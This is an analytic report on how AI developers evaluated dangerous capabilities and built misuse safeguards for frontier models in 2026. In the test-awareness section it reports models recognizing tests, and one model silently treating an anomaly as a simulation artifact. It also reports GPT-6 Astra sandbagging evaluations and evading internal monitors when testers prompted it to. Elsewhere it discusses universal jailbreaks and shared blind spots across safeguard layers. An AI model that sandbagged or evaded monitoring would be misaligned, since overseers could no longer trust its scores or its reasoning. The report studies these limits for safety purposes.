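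Letting a model use more computing power during a test reveals more capability for some models and tasks, but not others. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on cyber tasks in Deep Think mode, in which the model reasons for longer, and found no sign of higher capability even with a lot of computing power. Taking cost into account, this mode did considerably worse than the ordinary one. But Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the AI Security Institute's token limit.

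Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that others may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company puts into assessing the risk, and concludes that evaluations should be conservative. In the Gemini 3.7 Flash card, it warns only in the row on manipulation that tests may understate the model's abilities, but the warning also applies to CBRN and cyber.

Refusals can also lower a score. The Gemini 3.7 Flash card doesn't specify whether the experts used a version of the model that declined some dangerous requests. If they did, their modest average partly reflects the model's safety training, and an attacker with a jailbreak might get more help from it. Some of OpenAI's biology tests avoid this problem by using "helpful-only" versions, which are trained not to refuse.

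### Models that recognize tests or underperform on purpose

A test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in real use. According to Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.7 Flash can detect enough about its surroundings to tell a test from real use. This finding is in the table's misalignment row, but it is relevant to every negative result in the table.

A model that recognizes a test may carry on as usual rather than sandbag, which is researchers' term for underperforming on a test. Google DeepMind found several cases of this in its tests of Gemini 3 Pro. In one, the model noticed that the timestamp on an email it had just sent was two hours later than it should have been, attributed this to a "simulation artifact" and continued without mentioning it. In another, a calculator gave wrong answers, and the model reasoned that in such environments an odd tool might be there for a reason.

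The company ran automated checks for sandbagging in every domain, also read transcripts by hand in two, AI research and misalignment, and found no examples. It had some reason to trust the transcripts because, by its automated measures, 99.98% of the model's written reasoning was comprehensible and 99.85% was informative about the answer.

This kind of check becomes less reliable when a model can control what it writes while reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could underperform in evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to avoid detection, and OpenAI found Astra less prone overall to violating safety restrictions. The findings are therefore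 evidence that Astra can hide underperformance, not that it tends to. Still, when a model can do this, transcripts that show no sign of deliberate underperformance are much weaker evidence that its scores are real.

Gemini 3.7 Flash seems less worrying in this respect. According to Google DeepMind, it could not get around the restrictions of its test environment, and it did about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro on tests of stealth but was better at recognizing its situation. Google DeepMind reported in February that Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three challenges that test this awareness and that no earlier model could consistently solve. If awareness keeps improving faster than stealth, developers have some time to find better checks before models can combine the two.

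A model reaches Google DeepMind's TCL for these abilities if the company can't rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the GovAI analyst calls this definition "notably vague" and writes that it isn't clear which evaluations would determine whether a model has reached the level. This vagueness matters for weapons and cyber because all the other findings rest partly on the finding that the model is not good at deceiving its testers.

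### How developers respond to these limits

Developers don't claim that their tests are exhaustive, and they compensate mainly by leaving room for error. When Google DeepMind decides whether a model may have reached a CCL, it includes a safety margin to allow for the limits of its tests and threat models. Its alert thresholds add a second margin, which it calls a "safety buffer". If a model is below the alert threshold, Google DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular round of testing will not reach the CCL.

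This buffer is a sensible way to deal with small errors and with progress between tests. It gives much less protection once a model has crossed the alert threshold, as Gemini 3.7 Flash has in both domains. The assumption about the next models then no longer holds, and the company has to rely on examining each one more closely. The company can also move the alert threshold, which may be justified when the first one was too low, but moving it whenever a model reaches it would leave little protection.

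Another answer is to test repeatedly. Google DeepMind runs evaluations at fixed intervals and whenever it detects a large jump in capability, so a mistake about one model need not last long. Frequent releases make this harder. Google DeepMind's list of model cards dates Gemini 3.6 Flash to July 21, 2026, Gemini 3.7 Flash to August 13 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to September 2. The company reported full evaluations for only one of the three, but it assessed its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon, separately in October.

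Repeated testing also depends on noticing when a jump in capability has happened. For updated versions, Google DeepMind looks at general benchmarks and at facts such as a model's size and origin, and may run lighter versions of its dangerous-capability tests. These checks would probably catch a broad improvement, but they could miss a narrow one, such as a new skill at troubleshooting virology experiments, if the general benchmark scores barely changed and the company did not run the lighter tests.

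Outside experts can catch things that a company's own staff overlook. For Gemini 3 Pro, specialist groups used their own methods, and Google DeepMind found their results consistent with its own. Such agreement is more reassuring about mistakes that only one team would make than about limits that both teams share, such as a short testing period or tools that nobody has built yet. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* provides for outside experts "as needed" when a model crosses an alert threshold. The GovAI analyst would have more confidence in the framework if it specified when the company must ask for outside input.

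Of these measures, only monitoring after release can detect what people do with tools that did not exist during testing. Google DeepMind uses what it learns from monitoring and incidents to update its assessments. By then the model is already in use, so the company depends on its safeguards to limit the damage while it reassesses the model.

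## What do developers do when a threshold is reached or cannot be ruled out?

Developers often cannot tell from tests whether a model has reached a threshold. They usually respond with a precautionary designation, which means they treat the model as over the threshold because they cannot show that it is under. They then add the safeguards that a model over the threshold would need, and normally go ahead with the release.

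The reason to restrict a model that might be dangerous is that leaving a dangerous model unprotected would do far more damage than needlessly restricting a harmless one. If it would do, say, 50 times as much damage, restricting the model is the better choice whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. Tests with a few dozen attempts and a handful of experts can rarely show that the chance is below 2%, so a developer that reasons this way will restrict many harmless models.

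### Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give people with basic training serious help toward a biological weapon. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, kept the lighter ASL-2 safeguards.

OpenAI made a similar choice three months later with GPT-5. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares how companies test for dangerous abilities, lists the model as High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI wrote at the time that it had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards.

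Both companies could take this precaution and still sell their models, because a model at these levels may go on sale once its safeguards are in place. The precaution used some computing power and frustrated some biologists. It would be much more disruptive at OpenAI's Critical level, where the company must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

The designation also becomes less informative as models improve. In July 2026, OpenAI concluded that the GPT-5.6 models should be "precautionarily treated as High" in biology, partly because of their scores on tests that it suspected were saturated. Once most new models do well on the tests, a company can't rule out High for any of them, so the label covers both marginally worrying models and plainly dangerous ones.

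Anthropic seems to have placed the burden of proof differently for its higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. In 2026 it judged that neither Mythos 5 nor Mythos 5.1 had crossed that threshold, but acknowledged that both judgments were uncertain. If it had asked whether it could rule the danger out, as it did for Opus 4, the answer might well have been no. A company's choice of default matters because the same evidence can be described as "not crossed, with some uncertainty" or "not ruled out".

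### Four releases in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of its hacking ability. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations to find and fix flaws in their software. No capability threshold required this, because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has none for cyber. A company can evidently hold a model back without a threshold, but outsiders then have no written standard to check the decision or predict the next one. Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and kept Mythos 5 for approved users.

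OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely in July in three sizes: Sol (the most capable), Terra, and Luna (the cheapest). It treated all three as High in both biology and cyber. OpenAI says this was the first time it had rated the smaller models in a family High. It ruled out Critical for cyber because Sol found promising leads in well-protected software during attempts lasting several days, but never produced a complete working attack. It extended that finding to Terra and Luna because they did worse than Sol on simpler hacking tests.

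OpenAI released Sol and Terra with an extra layer of classifiers that Luna lacked, and reserved the most sensitive biology and cyber help for vetted users. Lighter safeguards are sensible for a weaker model only up to a point, because a cheaper model lets an attacker make more attempts for the same money, which partly makes up for its weakness.

OpenAI went ahead although the AI Security Institute had broken the cyber safeguards in every round of testing so far. The institute had found universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests without being redesigned for each one. OpenAI worked to fix those the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

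A month after that release, OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra. The company reached this conclusion on the night of August 6, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, and announced it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a pause after the model triggered OpenAI's safety protocols.

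On September 3, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical and released it the same day, less than four weeks after first warning that it might have. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version could do defensive work, such as reviewing code for flaws, but safeguards blocked it from creating exploits. OpenAI first gave a group of testers access for advanced cyber work and planned to extend that access to more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue.

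OpenAI also tightened its rules for using Astra internally. It isolated the model more strictly, encrypted saved copies, and monitored everything the model did, including its written reasoning. Staff could not use a model of this kind until it had passed an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

When testers asked Astra to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) highlighted a "substantial decline" in how well people can monitor the model through its reasoning, which makes this safeguard less reliable.

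New products can change the risk after a release decision. On September 29, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. A safeguard tested on hour-long conversations may not work as well on an agent that runs continuously. *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reported the same day that GPT-6.1 would probably be delayed.

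Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 but withheld it from the public for now. Only vetted cybersecurity experts received the model, to keep hackers from misusing it, according to eNCA's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that these experts get access through Google's Fairwind Program, without the usual guardrails. Google says the model has already found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide.

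In its October report on Argon, Google evaluates how much dangerous activity its safeguards cover and how well they resist jailbreaks, for both cyber and CBRN misuse. Restricting access also supports the company's case, since fewer people can misuse the model.

Anthropic limited who could use Mythos Preview, and Google did the same with Argon, while OpenAI mainly limited what the public could do with its model. A company that restricts access has to vet its users well and worry about stolen accounts, since one login may give access to the full model. If the model is open to everyone, the company depends much more on its classifiers and has to assume that many people will try to get past them.

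### Arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable

Once the safeguards are in place, the company has to judge whether the remaining risk is low enough. In principle, it could take each attack scenario, estimate how far the safeguards reduce the chance of success, and add up the expected harm that remains. OpenAI's looser standard requires its safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, with no figure for how much risk is too much.

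OpenAI argues that causing severe harm with GPT-5.6 takes a series of successful steps, with safeguards at each one. Suppose an attacker needs the model's help with five steps, and the safeguards block 80% of attempts at each. If the attacker gets one try per step and the failures are independent, the chance of getting through all five is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. Retries would improve the attacker's odds, but each blocked request also gives the company a chance to notice and ban the account.

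The calculation fails if a single jailbreak works at every step, because the attacker's chance of success is then roughly the chance of finding that jailbreak. OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks for this reason. It accepts that some will probably exist for any model and aims to make them slow and expensive to find. The AI Security Institute often needed only hours to find one, but OpenAI had shown it the exact wording of its policies and the reasoning of its safety monitor, which a real attacker would not see. How reassuring the chain argument is depends largely on how much this access helped, and the published results don't settle that.

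Google DeepMind requires a safety case for a model at a critical capability level (CCL). A safety case sets out the developer's reasoning so that reviewers can look for weak points. Its top claim might be that releasing the model with its safeguards will not appreciably increase the risk of a mass-casualty attack. For that claim to hold, the scenarios considered must cover the main routes to harm, the safeguards must block enough of the help an attacker needs, theft of the model's weights must be unlikely, and monitoring must reveal failures in time. Each of these conditions needs evidence, and a good safety case also states what would prove it wrong. For GPT-5.6, an obvious example would be a universal jailbreak that outsiders could easily find.

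OpenAI's closest equivalent is an internal Safeguards Report. OpenAI publishes a summary that leaves out details that might help attackers. This is a fair reason for secrecy, but outsiders who read the conclusion and general argument still can't check the parts most likely to fail.

To keep model weights from being stolen, OpenAI restricts access to them, limits what data can leave its systems, monitors for theft and has a team that looks for insider threats. OpenAI lists these measures in the GPT-5.6 card but does not specify what kind of attacker they should be able to stop, as Google DeepMind does with Security Level 2+.

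For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group read the Safeguards Report and made a recommendation, and the company then judged the safeguards sufficient for general release. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and is also responsible for the company's revenue, which makes it more important that the standard is clear enough for others to notice if the company lowers it.

### Counting what rivals already offer

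Under Google DeepMind's framework and several others, a company deciding how well to protect its model can take into account whether a competitor has already released an equally dangerous one with poor safeguards. Meta's top threshold includes a similar comparison.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which has the most detailed conditions, lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic had a similar clause in its October 2024 policy, and went further in its 2026 rewrite by dropping its unconditional commitment.

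The argument for these clauses is that strict safeguards inconvenience legitimate users and prevent few attacks when attackers can use a rival's poorly protected model. A company that holds back on principle may also lose customers to a careless one, and with them some of its influence over how the industry behaves.

This reasoning can be correct for each company individually but lead to a bad result when they all follow it. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, and an attacker has a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards on either one. If the attempts are independent, the attacker gets help from at least one model 99% of the time. If one company reduces the attacker's chance on its model to 5%, the attacker still succeeds 90.5% of the time. If both do, the attacker succeeds about 10% of the time. The first company to act reduces the risk by only 8.5 percentage points and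 could honestly conclude that the effort was hardly worth it, even though the two together would reduce the risk by about 89 points.

A lot therefore depends on whether the rival's behavior is fixed. When a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can add safeguards to the copies already in circulation, so the argument for counting those copies is strong. A company that runs its model on its own servers can still improve its safeguards, and may do so if a competitor sets an example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive argues that companies do follow such examples (Amodei, 2026). He writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. This is one executive's account of his own company's influence. But in the example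 above, even a modest chance of persuading the second company would be worth more than the direct benefit of the first one's safeguards.

The company also has to establish that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, which is difficult in practice. Some skeptics got this wrong when they compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, and a company eager to release would have an incentive to make the same mistake. OpenAI has promised to announce any change, which would let others check the comparison. Its promise to stay more protective than the rival helps less, because its safeguards would still be measured against those of the least careful developer.

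### Weighing the benefits

Developers also justify releases by pointing to their benefits. OpenAI called broad access to dual-use cyber abilities "currently a net positive" when it released GPT-5.6, because its testing suggested that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at using them in real attacks. Defenders could therefore harden their systems first, though OpenAI warned that this opportunity might narrow as models improved.

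Four weeks later, the company could not rule out that Astra could attack well-protected systems by itself. The July decision may still have been right for GPT-5.6, which could not do this. But an argument that depends on defenders having a head start needs to be checked again for every model, and software makers may need more than a month to patch the vulnerabilities they find.

In cybersecurity, a model's benefits can reduce the same risk it creates, because once a system's owner patches a flaw, nobody can exploit it there. In biology, a model that speeds up cancer research does nothing to stop someone else from using it to make a pathogen. The model might also speed up work on vaccines, but a vaccine takes much longer to deploy than a software patch. A biology model's benefits can therefore outweigh its harms without reducing the chance of a catastrophe.

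Open release makes the weighing harder still. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta considers the benefits of releasing a model openly alongside the risks. Open weights let researchers study a model closely and adapt it, and users don't have to depend on one company's prices or policies. But the developer can't take the weights back, ban a user or install a better classifier. Open release also affects other companies' assessments, because once a dangerous ability is freely available, every developer that includes rivals' models in its baseline can permanently count that ability as already available.

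### Anthropic's pause of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He said the company had found that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause had already delayed some launches. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

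The same announcement included a separate six-week delay to training the next model. Anthropic put that training off until January and may put it off again "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress". Johnson describes this as a delay to a model's release, while Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, calls it a training delay. The pause on general release has no end date and lasts until the classifiers are good enough.

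Anthropic said it paused because of a shortcoming in its safeguards. It did not announce that a model had crossed one of its capability thresholds. A residual risk assessment should be able to show that safeguards fall short, and companies rarely admit this in public. As with Mythos Preview, though, outsiders have little to check Anthropic's judgment against. Amodei's explanation includes no error rate or test that the classifiers must pass, so when releases resume it may be hard to tell whether the classifiers improved or the company became more willing to accept the risk.

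The pause is also limited to general release, so new models can still go to selected organizations, and models that are already public stay available. Its direct effect on the world's risk is probably small while rivals sell equally capable models, for the same reason that one company's better safeguards achieved little in the two-company example. Johnson reports that Amodei meant the pause partly to nudge those rivals to call for a larger halt.

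## How do the safeguards against these uses work?

The classifiers that Anthropic is trying to improve during its pause are one of several layers of protection. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, describes five current practices. Developers filter hazardous text out of the training data, train the model to behave safely, and test it before release, which helps them decide which safeguards it needs. Once people are using the model, developers monitor what they do and control who gets access to what.

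Suppose a user asks a model why an attempt to grow a dangerous pathogen keeps failing. If data filtering has worked, the model knows little about the subject. If it knows the answer, its training should lead it to refuse or answer only in general terms. A classifier can block the question before the model answers, or cut the answer off partway. The company can also pass the question to a weaker model. If the user keeps trying, the company may notice the pattern and ban the account.

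| Layer | What it sees | What it can do | What it should catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Training text, before anyone uses the model | Leave out hazardous documents | Knowledge that would leak if the later layers failed |
| Refusal training | The conversation | Refuse, or answer only in general terms | Openly dangerous requests, and dual-use ones where the detail is the danger |
| Classifier on the request | The user's message | Block it before the model answers | Requests that the model would wrongly answer |
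| Classifier on the answer | The answer as the model writes it | Stop it partway | Innocent-looking requests that lead to dangerous answers |
| Fallback | A request that a classifier has flagged | Pass it to a weaker model | Nothing new, but it makes false alarms less costly |
| Account review | Many conversations by the same user | Tighten limits or ban the user | Repeated attempts, and patterns that no single message reveals |

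### Removing hazardous text from the training data

Data filtering is the only one of these layers that doesn't depend on recognizing a dangerous request or answer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) groups it with other ways of limiting what a model can do, such as unlearning, which is meant to remove specific knowledge after training.

Some of the best public evidence comes from small models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from a training set and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. They then tried to undo the filtering by training these models on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material. The filtered models were far more resistant to this than models whose safeguards were added after training, and the filtering did no visible damage to their other abilities. But a filtered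 model could still use the dangerous information when the researchers included it in the prompt, as a search tool might.

Filtering training data is most valuable for open-weight models, because users who remove the other safeguards still can't easily teach the model what was filtered out. Filtering helps much less if the model can search the web.

Filtering training data also works only for abilities that come from identifiable documents. A model's skill at finding security flaws comes largely from being good with code in general, and no developer will filter out code. Some biological abilities may also come from general skill. Anthropic tested whether its Mythos-class models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a viral shell used in gene therapy. It had not explicitly trained them for this, but they did better than specialized protein models.

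Developers publish little about how they filter weapons-related material out of training data. In the training data section of the GPT-5.6 model card, OpenAI writes that it uses safety classifiers to reduce harmful content, and gives sexual content involving minors as its example. It doesn't mention weapons or hacking there, so readers can't tell from the section whether the model was trained on the most dangerous virology papers.

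### Refusals and partial answers

Developers used to train models either to help fully or to refuse, depending on whether the request broke a rule. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that this works poorly for biology and cybersecurity because the user's intent is often unclear, and many dual-use questions are safe to answer in outline but dangerous to answer in detail. A model with only these two options will refuse some students and give full instructions to some attackers who have a good cover story.

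OpenAI introduced an alternative, safe-completions, with GPT-5. This training focuses on whether the model's answer is safe instead of on the user's motives. According to OpenAI's paper, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, training penalizes answers that break the safety policy, with larger penalties for worse violations. Among safe answers, it rewards the more helpful ones, and it also rewards refusals that point the user to something useful. Someone who asks why a type of microbe is hard to grow might get an explanation of the general principles but not a list of conditions to try.

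OpenAI compared GPT-5's thinking model with o3, an earlier model trained on refusals, and found that GPT-5 was safer, especially on dual-use prompts, and much more helpful overall. Its failures were also less severe, which matters for weapons because an answer that goes slightly too far is much less dangerous than a complete procedure. But a partial answer still reveals more than a refusal, so the method depends heavily on where the developer draws the line between outline and detail.

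Training can also make a model harder to jailbreak. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks seeking help with cyberattacks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%, so about four fifths fewer got through with Astra. Refusal training alone would have been a poor defense for Sol, at least against attacks as good as those in the test, and it depended heavily on the safeguards around it.

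OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, so the model can refuse a question from one account that it would answer fully for another.

### Constitutional classifiers

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests is also trained to be helpful, and jailbreaks exploit that helpfulness. A classifier doesn't have this weakness because its only task is to judge whether a piece of text is dangerous.

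Anthropic's version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), is the best documented. The developers first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content the classifier should allow or block. (Anthropic uses the same word for the separate document that sets out Claude's values.) The allowed categories are as important as the forbidden ones, because the classifier has to learn to allow a recipe for mustard while blocking one for mustard gas.

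A language model then uses these rules to write large numbers of example requests and answers of both kinds. The developers translate the examples into other languages and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognize disguised harmful content. They also add harmless requests to reduce false alarms. When a new threat appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples, which is much faster than collecting real ones. Real requests for help with weapons are rare, and collecting answers to them would mean producing dangerous text.

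Anthropic trained two classifiers in this way. One checks the request. The other checks the answer as the model writes it, estimating after each token how likely the full answer is to be harmful. If the estimate gets too high, the system stops the answer.

In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against an unprotected model and 4.4% against one with the classifiers. The classifiers increased the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

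Human testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early prototype of Anthropic's classifier system without finding a universal jailbreak, but that prototype refused far too many harmless requests. The low false-alarm figure comes from a later version. When Anthropic put an updated system online for the public to attack in February 2025, someone found a universal jailbreak. A classifier can easily resist jailbreaks by blocking nearly everything, so a robustness figure means little without a false-alarm figure for the same version.

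#### The cheaper successor

Adding almost a quarter to the cost of every answer is expensive for a company with millions of users. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes a two-stage check that reduces this cost. The first stage uses very little compute and checks everything, then passes anything suspicious to a second classifier, which uses more compute and makes the final decision.

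The first stage can run with very little extra compute because it uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, which are numbers the model already computes as it processes text. Suppose the second-stage check adds 25% to the compute needed for an answer, the probe adds 0.1%, and the probe sends 2% of traffic to the second stage. The average added compute is then 0.1% + 0.02 × 25%, or 0.6%, compared with 25% if the second-stage check ran on all traffic.

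The drawback of this saving is that the second classifier never receives an attack that the probe misses. Developers therefore have to set a low threshold for the probe to flag content and rely on the second classifier to clear whatever is harmless.

The second stage also fixes a weakness in the original design. An answer can look harmless on its own but dangerous alongside the question, so the new classifier checks the whole exchange.

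| | First version (2025) | Successor (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Request and answer separately | The exchange as a whole, after a cheap check by a probe |
| Human testing | Over 3,000 hours, on a prototype, with no universal jailbreak | Over 1,700 hours, with no universal jailbreak |
| False alarms | 0.38 percentage points more refusals on ordinary traffic | 0.05% of ordinary traffic refused |
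| Computing cost | 23.7% more | One fortieth of the cost of running the full exchange check on everything |

Even the lower false-alarm rate produces many more false alarms than real catches. Suppose 10 in every million conversations are serious attempts to get help with a weapon. A classifier that wrongly stops 0.38% of the others would stop about 3,800 harmless conversations per million, and one that wrongly stops 0.05% would stop about 500. Nearly everyone stopped at either rate is innocent, so a company can't reasonably ban people because of a single flag.

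OpenAI uses a similar technique. The extra classifiers that it gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra but not Luna are activation classifiers, which monitor the model as it generates an answer and can intervene before it finishes. A separate system scans certain conversations and blocks unsafe answers in real time. OpenAI reports that its cyber safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. This could mean that far more attacks used to get through, or that the new safeguards stop a lot of harmless work. OpenAI acknowledges that they inconvenience legitimate users.

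### Passing flagged requests to a weaker model

Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5, both from June 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request related to cybersecurity, or to biology and chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic says it always tells the user when this happens. The same happens when the classifiers detect distillation, an attempt to use the model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic is concerned that someone could use distillation to release a model with similar abilities and no safeguards.

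Anthropic can lift the safeguards in one domain and keep them in others. Organizations in Project Glasswing get Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for approved biology researchers but keep the cyber ones. Biologists don't need help with hacking, so this seems better than a single trusted status that removes all the safeguards.

Fallback lets a company use a stricter classifier, because a wrongly flagged user gets a somewhat weaker answer instead of a refusal. If a refusal inconveniences a user ten times as much as the weaker answer, the company can accept ten times as many false alarms for the same total inconvenience, and so catch more attacks. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers cautiously, and they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That could still be far more often than the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues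 reported, though a session can contain many exchanges and the new classifiers cover a much wider range of content.

Most of the extra coverage is in biology. Anthropic used to block only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It was no longer certain that this was enough, partly because well-resourced attackers might want help with risky research that doesn't mention weapons and models had become better at real scientific work. It had Fable 5 pass on most requests about biology and chemistry rather than delay the release until it could separate dangerous requests from safe ones more precisely.

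The 5% average is therefore a poor guide to how often a particular user will see a fallback. A marketing copywriter may never see one, while a virologist may rarely get an answer from Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several outside organizations couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. Professional testers couldn't readily tell which model was answering, despite Anthropic's promise to inform users.

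In Anthropic's own cyber tests, where nobody tried to evade the classifiers, they prevented Fable 5 from making any progress. Other testers did try to evade them. A bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short initial testing period. Like OpenAI, Anthropic doesn't expect to eliminate universal jailbreaks, only to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

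Falling back to a weaker model is only as safe as that model. Anthropic describes Opus 4.8, the fallback model, as "a highly capable model in its own right", and it still needs its own safeguards against the requests it receives. If Anthropic later replaces it with a stronger model, the company will have to check again that the replacement is weak enough to serve as the fallback.

When GPT-5.6 blocks a request, users can choose to retry it on a less capable model in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. This gives them more control over which model does their work but requires an extra step.

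### Watching accounts

The safeguards described so far mostly check a single request or conversation, but an attacker may need dozens of answers that each look innocent. OpenAI therefore runs automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. For Astra, it gave more context to the systems that monitor high-risk users, so they can connect requests that would otherwise seem unrelated.

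A company can do this only if it keeps the conversations for a while. Anthropic requires all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models at that level to be kept for 30 days, including traffic that comes through other companies' platforms. It promises not to train new models on the data, to log every time a person views it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. It also uses the data to find false alarms, which helps customers.

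Businesses with confidential data have reason to object to this kind of monitoring. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced Private Safety Processing, which The American Bazaar's *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (2026) describes as a way to detect misuse without exposing sensitive conversations. If such systems work well, it will be easier for AI companies to monitor the customers who now insist on the most privacy.

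Keeping records for a month is less useful against threats that develop slowly. In the Active Site trial, novices worked for eight weeks on tasks that model only part of making a virus. A real project could take much longer, and the company might delete the early questions before the later ones looked suspicious, unless something had led it to keep them.

A slow project gives the company time to act. If it bans someone in the third week of a year-long effort, the answers they already have may be of little use. But a hacker may need only one working exploit, and a ban an hour later won't stop them from using it. Safeguards against cyberattacks therefore have to rely more on the layers that act immediately.

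Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), people who break the rules or get around safeguards may lose access or face other penalties. A ban only partly solves the problem, because the person may open another account or switch to another company. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that some companies' safeguards were far easier to jailbreak than others', and warns that attackers may look for the company with the weakest ones.

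### Common practice and thin evidence

The leading developers now use much the same layers of safeguards. Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon covers safety measures in training, protections that operate while the model is answering, action against accounts, and trusted access. OpenAI and Anthropic also use all four.

OpenAI's November 2026 overview extends the idea of layers to every stage of a model's life. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Before releasing a model to the public, OpenAI also studies the alerts from its own employees' use. This works well for finding false alarms and cases where the model misbehaves by itself, but it probably reveals less about misuse, since few employees use the model to try to build weapons.

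It is much easier to find out which layers of safeguards a company has than how well they work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that limited evidence of how well safeguards work across real uses is a key challenge for policymakers. It also notes that developers vary widely in how much they disclose. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) found that developers' safety frameworks name general measures, such as refusal training and monitoring of requests and answers, but give few specifics.

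The published figures are also hard to compare. OpenAI's 91.5% and Anthropic's 4.4% come from tests that each company designed itself, with different attacks and different definitions of success. OpenAI tested its model without its classifiers, while Anthropic tested its model with them.

The best evidence is for classifiers, because a developer can attack them thousands of times and count the failures. Account review is much harder to assess because a company knows how many people it has banned but not how many attackers it missed.

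### Why the layers may fail together

Clifford concludes in *Preventing AI Misuse* that none of the available methods is wholly reliable. The usual approach is to combine them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this strategy, called defence-in-depth, as a way to limit the damage when one safeguard fails. It helps less when the same attacks defeat several safeguards.

Suppose a system has three layers, and each misses 10% of attacks when tested alone. If the failures are independent, 1 in 1,000 attacks (0.1³) gets past all three. Suppose instead that 5% of attacks use a disguise that none of the layers can detect. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so it misses about 5.3% of the remaining attacks. If those failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, or just over 5%. That is 50 times as many as in the first case, although each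 layer's test score is the same. Adding a fourth layer that can't detect the disguise either would make almost no difference.

Several of the layers in use have something in common that could give them the same blind spot. Anthropic's first request and answer classifiers learned from examples based on the same written rules, so neither would have been trained on a danger that the rules left out. A probe reads the activations of the model it protects, so if that model doesn't recognize what a disguised request is really about, the probe may not either.

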